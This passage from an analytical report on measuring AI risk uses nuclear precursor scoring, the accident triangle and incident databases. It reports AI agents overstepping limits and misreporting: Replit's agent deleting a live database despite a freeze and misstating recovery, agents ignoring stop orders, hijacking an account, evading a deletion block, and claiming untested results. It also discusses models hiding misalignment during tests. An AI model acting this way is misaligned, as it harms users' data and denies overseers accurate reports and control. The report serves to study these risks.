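Even that modest score relied on hindsight. The calculation depends on the chance that operators fail to recognise a stuck valve and close it off, and Corcoran writes that few reactor engineers before 1979 would have believed operators could fail in this way. An analyst who shared that confidence would have scored the event lower. The event was the best evidence against the assumption that operators would not fail, so a good programme ranks precursors and also uses them to correct its model.

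### Scoring the Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It told him he could not undo the deletion, but he tried and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' live databases from their development databases.

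This was a deployment failure, and it sounds like a precursor. But a precursor of what? The table sets it against three larger accidents.

| Larger accident | Steps the incident contained | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of the customer's data | The agent had permission to delete live data, broke the freeze and deleted the database without an approval check | A working way to restore the data, and a user willing to try it |
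| Mass injury or billion-dollar damage | The same steps, but in a database that could not cause harm on this scale | The limited importance of the data. In a hospital, backups and manual procedures would also stand in the way |
| Loss of control over the agent | The agent acted against an instruction and gave false information about recovery | The user could see the damage, withdraw the agent's access and stop it |

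The score for permanent data loss is high. Suppose that restoring a database fails 5% of the time, and that 20% of users would believe the agent and give up. The chance of losing the data is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.8), or 24%. By nuclear standards that would be an extremely serious precursor, although the accident here is the loss of one customer's business records.

For mass injury, the score is zero, because no sequence of further failures would let this database injure 50 people. An analyst can get a higher score only by imagining the same agent somewhere else, such as a hospital. Suppose the hospital's backups fail 5% of the time, staff then fail to switch to paper records 10% of the time, and such a breakdown seriously injures more than 50 patients 1% of the time. The score is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 20,000, which would exceed the NRC's threshold for a precursor. But that score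 describes a hypothetical incident rather than what happened to Lemkin. It assumes that a hospital would give the agent the same access, and the incident provides no evidence of how many hospitals would. Nuclear analysts rarely face this problem because every reactor has a core that can melt.

Loss of control is harder to score. The agent's false statement about recovery could have been an ordinary mistake, since language models often get facts about their own software environment wrong. It would be more worrying if the agent was trying to stop Lemkin from discovering or repairing the damage. His posts do not show which it was, though a mistake is the simpler explanation. Either way, the agent made no apparent effort to keep its access or prevent anyone from stopping it, so nearly all the steps of a loss-of-control accident were missing.

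All three analyses use the same facts. People disagree about whether the incident was a serious warning mostly because they have different accidents in mind, so a score is meaningless unless we know which accident it refers to.

### What AI lacks

Nuclear analysts agreed on core damage as the outcome to avoid, and the Reactor Safety Study had mapped many of the routes to it four years before the programme began. Sattison considers this level of understanding a requirement, because analysts need confidence that they have identified the important accident sequences, and an event that fits nowhere in the model is a sign that the model is inadequate. AI has no equivalent of core damage that applies to medical chatbots, coding agents and trading software alike. Carlucci and colleagues found no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps.

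An AI programme could start with an imperfect model. The first nuclear models were standard event trees for two reactor designs, with four starting events such as a loss of outside power. They left out most differences between plants, but Sattison judges them adequate for estimating risk across the industry. A comparable first model for AI might cover only coding agents with access to live systems and only one outcome, such as the unrecoverable loss of a customer's data. Such a model could be tested, though it would not cover weapons or the end of civilisation.

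Failure rates for safeguards are also missing. The nuclear analysts divided the number of times a safety function failed by the number of times it had been needed or tested. The same calculation for AI would require knowing how many agents were ordered not to change anything and how many of them disobeyed. Press reports cover some of the cases in which agents disobeyed but none in which they obeyed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, were legally required to report in a standard format, and the NRC's permanent on-site inspectors could notice if they didn't.

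AI developers could measure some of these rates without waiting for accidents. A company can test whether its backups restore a database, or send a forbidden command to see whether the approval system blocks it. Records of several safeguards failing together would be especially useful. In the invented example with the shared login service, about two events a year would get past three safeguards, instead of the predicted one. One year of data couldn't distinguish those rates, but ten years probably could. The National Academy of Engineering recommends using precursors to check whether failures that a model treats as independent really are.

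Ten years is a long time in AI, however. A reactor runs for decades, so engineers can reasonably use last year's failure rate for a pump to predict next year's, but an AI developer may replace the model inside a product several times a year. Repairs also change the system. Replit sensibly promised to separate the databases, but a score based on the old arrangement would not describe the new one. Failure rates for ordinary safeguards such as backups should carry over from one AI model to the next, but rates may not carry over if they depend on the model's behaviour, such as how often it obeys a freeze, or if they describe a monitor that a more capable model could learn to evade.

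The Academy's committee doubted that anyone could precisely define reportable precursors for a new or immature technology. For now, recording which safeguards failed, which worked and which the event never tested would be more honest than assigning a score. Analysts could use that record to calculate a score later if the missing rates become available.

### Catastrophes that might give no warning

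Corcoran thinks that severe accidents without precursors are rare, and that the ones that seem to come from nowhere had precursors that people failed to recognise. This is plausible as a statement about history, but it is almost impossible to refute, because investigators who know how an accident ended can nearly always find some earlier condition that contributed to it. Such a condition counts as a warning only if people could have recognised it beforehand.

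AI raises a further difficulty because an AI system, unlike a reactor, might deliberately hide its faults. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has aims that conflict with its developers' aims and understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. It would then have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed in acting against them. Its record up to that point might contain no precursors, and developers might take the clean record as a reason to give it more access.

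The usual reply is that deception is difficult, and systems would attempt it before they were good at it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to have acceptable values than to fake them convincingly. If capabilities improve gradually, some earlier system with the same bad aims should misjudge its chances, tell an inconsistent lie or try to copy itself to a server it can't reach. Developers would see these failures in time to respond.

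The disagreement is about how often a misaligned model would give itself away. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. If a misaligned model had a 1% chance of giving itself away in each independent test, 500 clean tests would reduce the 10% to less than 0.1%. If it would never give itself away while being tested, the same 500 results would leave the figure at 10%, and more tests of the same kind would not change it.

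Both sides can accept that today's models make clumsy attempts, so finding some doesn't settle the disagreement. They expect different things as models improve. If the reply is right, developers should keep catching attempts at each new level of ability, and the attempts should become more sophisticated before any succeeds. Training that removes the underlying motive should also improve behaviour when the model has no reason to think anyone is watching. If Bostrom's argument is right, detected attempts will become rarer as models get better at recognising tests, while behaviour outside the tests will improve less or not at all.

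One experiment shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a new form of training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the reduction. The 0.4% rate is therefore consistent with either view, although the original 13% supports the reply because the earlier behaviour was easy to catch.

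The reply also works only if people have enough time to act between the first visible attempt and the first successful one. Gradual improvement makes this likely but does not guarantee it, particularly if a developer releases a much more capable model after a single training run. And if developers respond to each clumsy attempt in the usual way, by training until it disappears from their tests, they may select for models that conceal such attempts better, and so lose the later warnings.

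Even if Bostrom is right, some precursors would remain visible. The NRC scores a broken generator even when no accident has begun, and an AI developer could score an unmonitored agent or an untested shutdown command the same way. A system could hide its aims more easily than it could hide the fact that nobody reviews its changes. Developers could rank these gaps by how much damage an agent could do through each one. They could not turn the ranking into a yearly probability, because they would also need to know how often an agent would try to exploit the gaps.

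## Whether many small failures predict a large one

Counting incidents is a popular substitute for scoring them because it doesn't require a model of the accident each one might have become. If AI failures double in a year, people naturally infer that something much worse has become more likely. Workplace safety specialists have argued over this inference since 1931, when the American safety pioneer Herbert Heinrich published the ratio that made it famous.

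### The accident triangle

Heinrich claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury. The numbers form a triangle when drawn in layers with the harmless accidents at the bottom. Many safety managers concluded that shrinking the base would shrink the top, so a factory that halved its stumbles and cuts would also halve its deaths. They also thought the factory could learn how to prevent deaths by studying the stumbles and cuts, which are far more common.

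Almost any collection of accidents contains more mild ones than serious ones, so even if the ratio is right, it is little evidence that reducing mild accidents would reduce serious ones. That would happen only if the two kinds share causes and the same remedy prevents both.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls the conclusion a myth. Manuele, a safety consultant who had reviewed more than 1,700 investigation reports, could not find the research behind Heinrich's numbers, so nobody can now check how Heinrich collected his cases. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from.

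Manuele also rejects Heinrich's account of what causes accidents. Heinrich blamed 88% of them on unsafe acts and 10% on unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, so his followers concentrated on correcting workers. Manuele thinks the causes lie mostly in how managers and designers set up the work. He describes a plant that produces a highly toxic gas with no colour or smell. An auditor recommends replacing the worn-out detection system, but managers refuse and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the enclosed area without testing the air. Eventually the detector and the alarm fail, and the gas kills an employee.

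The injury log at such a plant could be empty until the day of the death. The auditor's advice, the frequent calls to repair the detectors and the untested entries were all warnings, but none of them injured anyone.

Manuele also quotes a study of 91,773 cases in Pennsylvania in 1953, which found hazardous physical conditions behind 92% of non-fatal injuries and 94% of fatal ones, far above Heinrich's 10%. The similar percentages don't show that fatal and non-fatal injuries have the same causes, which would support the triangle, because the category is so broad that it includes both a wet floor and a leaking gas pipe.

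### Mines and a refinery

Better evidence for the triangle comes from mining. Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), and Susan Moore combined two public databases from the federal mine safety regulator. The data covered 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012, most of them sand and gravel operations, according to NIOSH's *The “safety triangle”* (2018). Yorio and Moore calculated how the chance of a death at a mine depended on the number of earlier near misses and lesser injuries there.

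Less serious events helped predict a later death at the same mine. The effect weakened steadily as severity fell, as the triangle implies, when Yorio and Moore graded injuries by working days lost, but not when they used the regulator's severity categories. NIOSH reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they may be too small for a mine manager to act on.

Minor injuries may predict deaths even when preventing those injuries would not prevent deaths. Suppose a badly run mine has many crushed fingers and many deaths because its crews are exhausted. The finger injuries predict the deaths, but thicker gloves would reduce only the finger injuries. NIOSH names the common causes of minor injuries and deaths as an important question for future research, and the case for preventing minor injuries in order to reduce deaths depends on the answer.

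The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows what can happen when managers track the wrong kind of small failure. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the refinery's low personal injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of this kind of danger. Yet the liquid in the tower had also risen too high during most earlier start-ups of the unit, and the same stack had already had eight serious releases of flammable material.

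Minor injuries can fall sharply while expected deaths barely change. Suppose that over several decades a refinery's slips and cuts cause 1,000 minor injuries and one death, while its explosions cause ten minor injuries and nine deaths. Halving the slips and cuts would remove nearly half of all minor injuries but lower expected deaths only from 10 to 9.5.

The mining and refinery evidence is compatible. Small events are useful predictors of a large one when they involve the same hazard and the same weakened safeguards, so that the difference in outcome is mostly luck. A vapour release that does not ignite is strong evidence about the chance of an explosion, whereas a sprained ankle mostly predicts similar minor injuries. Nuclear analysts apply the same requirement when they ask which accident an event is a precursor of. The mining study also indicates that a count of small events can have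 some predictive value even when nobody has traced the mechanism, at least within a single workplace, where the same managers, equipment and habits contribute to both small and large events.

### Why the total says little about the largest losses

Even if small and large losses come from one process, their total number is a poor guide to the worst of them. Insurers often describe large losses with a power law:

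N(x) = N₀ × (m ÷ x)^α

N₀ is the number of losses a year above some small size m, N(x) is the number above a larger size x, and α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. The table compares two invented industries, each with 1,000 losses a year above $1,000.

| Size of loss | Losses a year above this size if α = 1 | Losses a year above this size if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
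| $10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

One of the two industries is a million times more likely to suffer a billion-dollar loss, the threshold for catastrophe in California's law, but an analyst who only counted incidents would think them equally dangerous. Recording the size of each loss would reveal the difference within a year, because one industry would have about 100 losses above $10,000 and the other about ten. A modest sample of AI incidents with reliable loss figures would therefore be more useful for predicting catastrophe than a complete list without them.

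The formula applies only if the same process produces both the $10,000 losses and the billion-dollar ones. Texas City shows the problem with that assumption, because no curve fitted to the refinery's minor injuries would have predicted the explosion.

### What the AI databases count

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the triangle's reasoning to AI. It ends by suggesting that every serious incident "may have antecedents in lower severity incidents", so responding to fast-growing types of incident could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the rest of the study is one of the best reasons to distrust the incident counts. This criticism comes partly from someone who knows the data well, Sean McGregor, who introduced the AI Incident Database in a 2021 paper.

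Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025, incidents had an average of more than four reports each. The OECD's monitor lists about fourteen times as many entries, partly because it includes hazards. A gap that large has more to do with how cases are collected than with AI itself. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects no cases of its own. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), it uses a language model to sort the database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. If the tracker and the database show the same trend, the tracker therefore does not independently confirm it.

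The count of AI failures can rise because AI fails more often per use, because people use it more, or because journalists report more of its failures. Separating these causes requires a denominator, such as the number of conversations or miles driven. For most AI systems, nobody outside the developer has one.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing two months for slow press coverage raised this only to 0.199, which was not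 statistically significant. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase such as "rapid expansion", the phases from the two sources matched 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance.

State collision records and the measure based on the AI Incident Database sometimes moved in opposite directions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's records then fell almost to zero, but press attention pushed the database measure up slightly. A regulator relying on the database would have seen a growing problem when Cruise had already taken its cars off the road.

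From December 2020 to November 2024 the database gained 39 self-driving incidents while cars in California drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, or roughly 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over those four years, though chance could easily explain the decline. Self-driving is the best-documented part of the AI record, but even this rate is imprecise because the incidents came from several states and the miles only from California. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of stars that programmers had given to eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars measure interest in the tools rather than the number of fakes made with them, and a single fraudster can make thousands.

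A news article based on an incident database can also look to readers like independent confirmation of the database's claims. In an informal round-up, the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, *The Guardian* reported the claim under a headline that called it a study's finding.

The severity ratings are even weaker evidence because they reflect judgements about national security, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge are a poor substitute for physical harm. Of 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, analysts had rated 33 negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. The researchers point out that fatal crashes, including those involving a Tesla in May 2016 and an Uber test car in March 2018, do not appear as severe. These crashes are not among the three substantial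 incidents either, one of which concerns allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. We therefore can't use the ratings to estimate how many minor crashes occur for each fatal one, even though the negligible and minor incidents make up 96% of the total and resemble the broad base of a triangle.

Experts rating harm do not agree much either. MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to read reports of ten incidents and rate ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a result usually called "fair". Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, and MIT concluded that automated sorting is viable. It probably is, but a model can meet that low standard and still judge severity unreliably. In the mining study, even switching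 between two established severity scales made the triangle appear or disappear, and AI incidents have no measure of severity as simple as days off work.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing measure of usage against which frontier AI incidents can be compared. They report an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the lead researcher's employer. The company built an incident index from incident databases, company disclosures and litigation, and a usage index from message volumes, business spending and the amount of text processed. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year.

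Over two years, incidents rose fourfold and use rose about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80%. Trout and colleagues attribute the fall partly to better models and partly to users learning where the models work, but warn that the data are too noisy, and cover too short a period, for strong conclusions. A chatbot error that made headlines in 2023 may also have been too ordinary to report in 2025, which would make incidents per use seem to fall even if the chatbots had not improved.

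If the 80% figure is right, it is reassuring for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot today, but less so about catastrophe. On these figures, F, the number of initiating failures a year in the escalation formula, quadrupled. The yearly risk would still have risen unless the safeguards after the initial failure had become at least four times as effective, or the additional failures were of kinds that cannot escalate.

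Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses appear to be growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

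A sequence of worsening examples is weak evidence that the distribution of losses has changed. When there are more incidents, the largest loss tends to be larger, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before. Under the power law, if the number of losses quadruples, the largest loss in a typical year becomes about four times as large if α is 1, and about twice as large if α is 2. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is far bigger than that, but the refund was a famous loss, and nobody has shown it was the largest of its year. The later figures are claims and forecasts, which courts may reduce or reject. To show that the tail is getting thicker, an insurer would need to find that a growing share of incidents cause losses above some fixed amount.

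The underwriting company also has a commercial interest in arguing that failure rates are falling while losses grow, because the first makes AI insurable and the second makes insurance worth buying. The strongest support for growing losses, which doesn't depend on the list of cases, is that the same mistake does more damage as businesses connect AI to more valuable systems. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does little harm on a student's laptop but a great deal in a bank. As with Replit's agent and the hypothetical hospital, though, the smaller incident does not show how many banks would give an agent such access.

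### The scheming incidents on X

Newspapers don't report most of the failures that occur when programmers use coding agents, but users often post screenshots of strange behaviour on X. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory tests, where the unusual setup may itself cause a model to behave oddly.

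The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, described a problem or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model made by Anthropic, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and innocent explanations had to be less plausible. 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

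Not all 698 incidents are cases of scheming. The researchers count an incident as "scheming-related" if it shows either misalignment or concealment, so an agent that openly ignores an order qualifies. Most scores were low, with 516 incidents scoring 5, only 30 scoring 7 or more, and none scoring 9.

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent lost access to the messaging service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. The only incident to score 8 began when the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting software package, rejected an agent's code. The agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did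 not call for anything like this.

The most suspicious incidents were not the most harmful ones. The blog post upset one person and did little other damage. An Amazon coding tool caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a software environment, and an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstanding or gullibility may explain these larger losses better than scheming. The incidents are hard to arrange in a triangle because a triangle needs a single scale of severity, and scoring them by deceit ranks them differently from scoring them by damage.

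The researchers tested their scoring method on 52 posts. Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other, at 0.77 against 0.70 on the measure that MIT used. But the researchers chose those posts to include clear examples, whereas only 895 of the 183,420 posts that Claude scored in the main study, about one in 200, reached 5. When high scores are this rare, even a small error rate can account for many of them. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2% of the posts, 367 of the 895 would be errors, or about two in five.

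Monthly incidents rose much faster than the posts from which they came:

| Measure on X | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The rise in incidents is almost certainly not due to random variation or to a steady rate of false alarms, since the number of false alarms would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts. The comparison also makes a surge of interest in the subject a less likely explanation. However, people may have changed what they post. If users had learned to attach full screenshots instead of just complaining, more posts would have reached a score of 5 without any change in the models.

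Greater use is the other obvious explanation. If frontier AI use kept growing at the pace that Trout and colleagues estimate, it would have increased about 1.65-fold in the four months between the first and last periods, which would leave a threefold rise unexplained. However, use of agents probably grew faster than use of AI overall. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models better suited to agents during the study. An agent with access to files and accounts can disobey in ways that a chatbot cannot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot show whether models have become more inclined to scheme, because they do not know how often a model could have schemed but didn't.

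None of the 698 incidents was catastrophic, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each incident had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, this result would rule out only chances above about 1 in 230, with 95% confidence. At 319 incidents a month, a chance just below that limit would still produce more than one catastrophe a month on average. The true chance is almost certainly far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from outside the dataset, chiefly from how little access most of these agents had.

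Some of the incidents predict particular larger failures. In one, an agent was blocked from deleting files with the usual command and deleted them another way. The same steps would get around the same kind of block at a company where the files mattered more. Other agents reported results for tests they had never run, which is a warning for any organisation that plans to let agents certify that their own work is safe. Neither behaviour is strong evidence about whether an agent would resist being shut down. In several of the published examples, the agent admitted what it had done when the user confronted it, whereas a loss of control would require it to keep deceiving people or evading their commands.

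For that reason, the mix of incidents matters more than the number. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend tracking whether a growing share look strategic rather than mistaken. Only about 4% of the 698 incidents scored 7 or above. If people used agents five times as much, the total would rise but that share should stay roughly the same. A higher share would therefore be better evidence that the models had changed. A lower share would be as ambiguous as a clean test record, because users can post only the deceptions they notice.

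## Mechanisms that turn a local failure into a wide one

Most of the incidents users posted on X harmed one person or one company. There is at least some evidence for five bridging mechanisms, the causal processes that can carry such a failure to a wider system. Tight coupling and correlated failure spread the harm. Normalisation of deviance and competitive pressure weaken the safeguards that would contain it. Misplaced reliance on AI output can do either.

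### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

After studying the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted technologies by two properties in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so fast or so rigidly that nobody can pause the process or switch to another method. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely harms another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine unexpectedly and do damage before anyone works out what is happening.

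Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought the structure of such systems makes them inevitable, even if rare. He also thought extra safeguards could backfire, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. For example, the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device.

The "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010 shows how fast trouble can spread between automated systems. According to a joint report that the two main US market regulators published that September, investors were already nervous about Greek debt when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and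 soon began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster into a falling market.

The futures lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms' systems then automatically stopped trading. This was prudent for each firm, but it left so few buyers that some well-known companies' shares sold for a penny. This could happen without any program malfunctioning.

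At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the futures began to recover. Individual shares took longer, but most had returned to sensible prices by 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier levels, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

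The five-second pause worked even though nobody yet understood the crash. It was long enough because there were still buyers and the market traded financial contracts, which exchanges can cancel. A pause would also stop an AI agent that was deleting files or sending money abroad, but it would not recover the files or money already gone.

The trigger is still disputed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same futures with orders he meant to cancel, and economists disagree about how much he contributed. A larger weakness of the theory is that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst can easily find both in a system after it has had an accident. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that constant training and a willingness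 to let junior staff raise alarms kept serious accidents very rare. Perrow could reply that serious accidents still happen, but then a good safety record could hardly count as evidence against his theory.

The theory is still useful for deciding where to look. A chatbot is loosely coupled to other systems if a person reads its answers before anything acts on them, while agents that buy, sell or change software in response to other agents' actions are more tightly coupled. A company can check this by measuring the time between each action and the next system's response.

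### Correlated failure

In a correlated failure, systems fail together because they share a flaw, whereas tight coupling spreads trouble from one system to the next. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed correlated failure mathematically in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with extending the concern in 2022 to foundation models, the large models on which companies build many different products.

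A flaw causes widespread harm only if it lies in a part that many systems share, something triggers it in many places at about the same time, and the users lack an independent fallback. All three conditions held on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. An ordinary programming error caused these losses, though most were lost business rather than the property damage that California's law counts.

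An AI update has caused a much milder failure of this kind. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which began flattering its users and endorsing some of their worst ideas. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Central control spreads a flaw quickly, but because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could also correct it for everyone. Companies that run their own copies of a downloaded model would each have to install a fix, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

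Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of AI agents make forecasts on 50 questions and recorded which ones each agent got wrong. For agents running on the same model, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated. It was 0.83 for Mistral, 0.68 for GLM4 and 0.59 for Llama, all older than the leading models of 2026.

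A standard formula converts the correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. The correlation also makes one agent a poor check on another. A single agent is wrong about 30% of the time, but once one agent has made a mistake, the chance that a second makes it too is about 77%.

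A company could instead buy its checker from a different developer, which should help, though perhaps less each year. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that such measurements depend on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they compare. If half of a test is trivial and the other half impossible, every model fails the same half, and their errors correlate perfectly even if the models have nothing else in common. Accounting for question difficulty would therefore reduce the excess agreement that researchers find.

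This is a good objection to calling a particular number the level of monoculture, and it matters to a buyer deciding whether a second supplier is worth the money. It is less reassuring for someone relying on two models as separate safeguards, because a dangerous command that both miss gets through whether the cause was shared training data or a command that was hard to recognise. The relevant test would use dangerous commands, since agreement on forecasting questions may not carry over to them.

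Sharing a model also has benefits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reports that Peng and Garg found in 2024 that in markets such as hiring, it can help applicants identify suitable matches, though outcomes for high-risk individuals vary more. A hundred companies that each built their own model might have more failures in total than if they shared one, but at different times. Insurers and regulators worry about correlated failures because a hundred in one morning can exhaust repair crews and backups that could easily handle two a week.

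### Misplaced reliance on AI output

A false answer spreads when the person who could check it doesn't, and other people then act on it because they trust that person. For serious harm, the answer must also concern something dangerous and lead to an action that is hard to undo. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes an incident in which all of these conditions appear. That spring, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act on it.

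Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account in more detail:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
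4. The military prepared to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's error and stopped.

The government has neither publicly confirmed nor denied any of this. The account rests on anonymous sources, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four for the move to intercept the ship but only two for the preparations to board it. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which supplied the intelligence about the manifest, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China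 ship*. The only official statement came from an unnamed defence official, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, who said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on the press reports, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, so it is not independent evidence.

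If CNN's account is right, the safeguard that worked was a late human review. Nobody has said publicly what prompted it. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, so the review may have depended on someone's initiative rather than on a required step. The earlier safeguards failed together. The analyst evidently did not catch the error, and the second use of AI made the report look like the ones commanders usually trust. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have taken almost no effort to add and might have prompted the same review hours or days earlier.

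One source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement about what would have followed a boarding. American officials made a similar error in 1993, when they accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until an inspection at a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. Intelligence agencies could therefore make this mistake without a chatbot, and several steps lie between a false cargo report and a war. The case is only partly reassuring, because nobody boarded the *Yinhe* by force.

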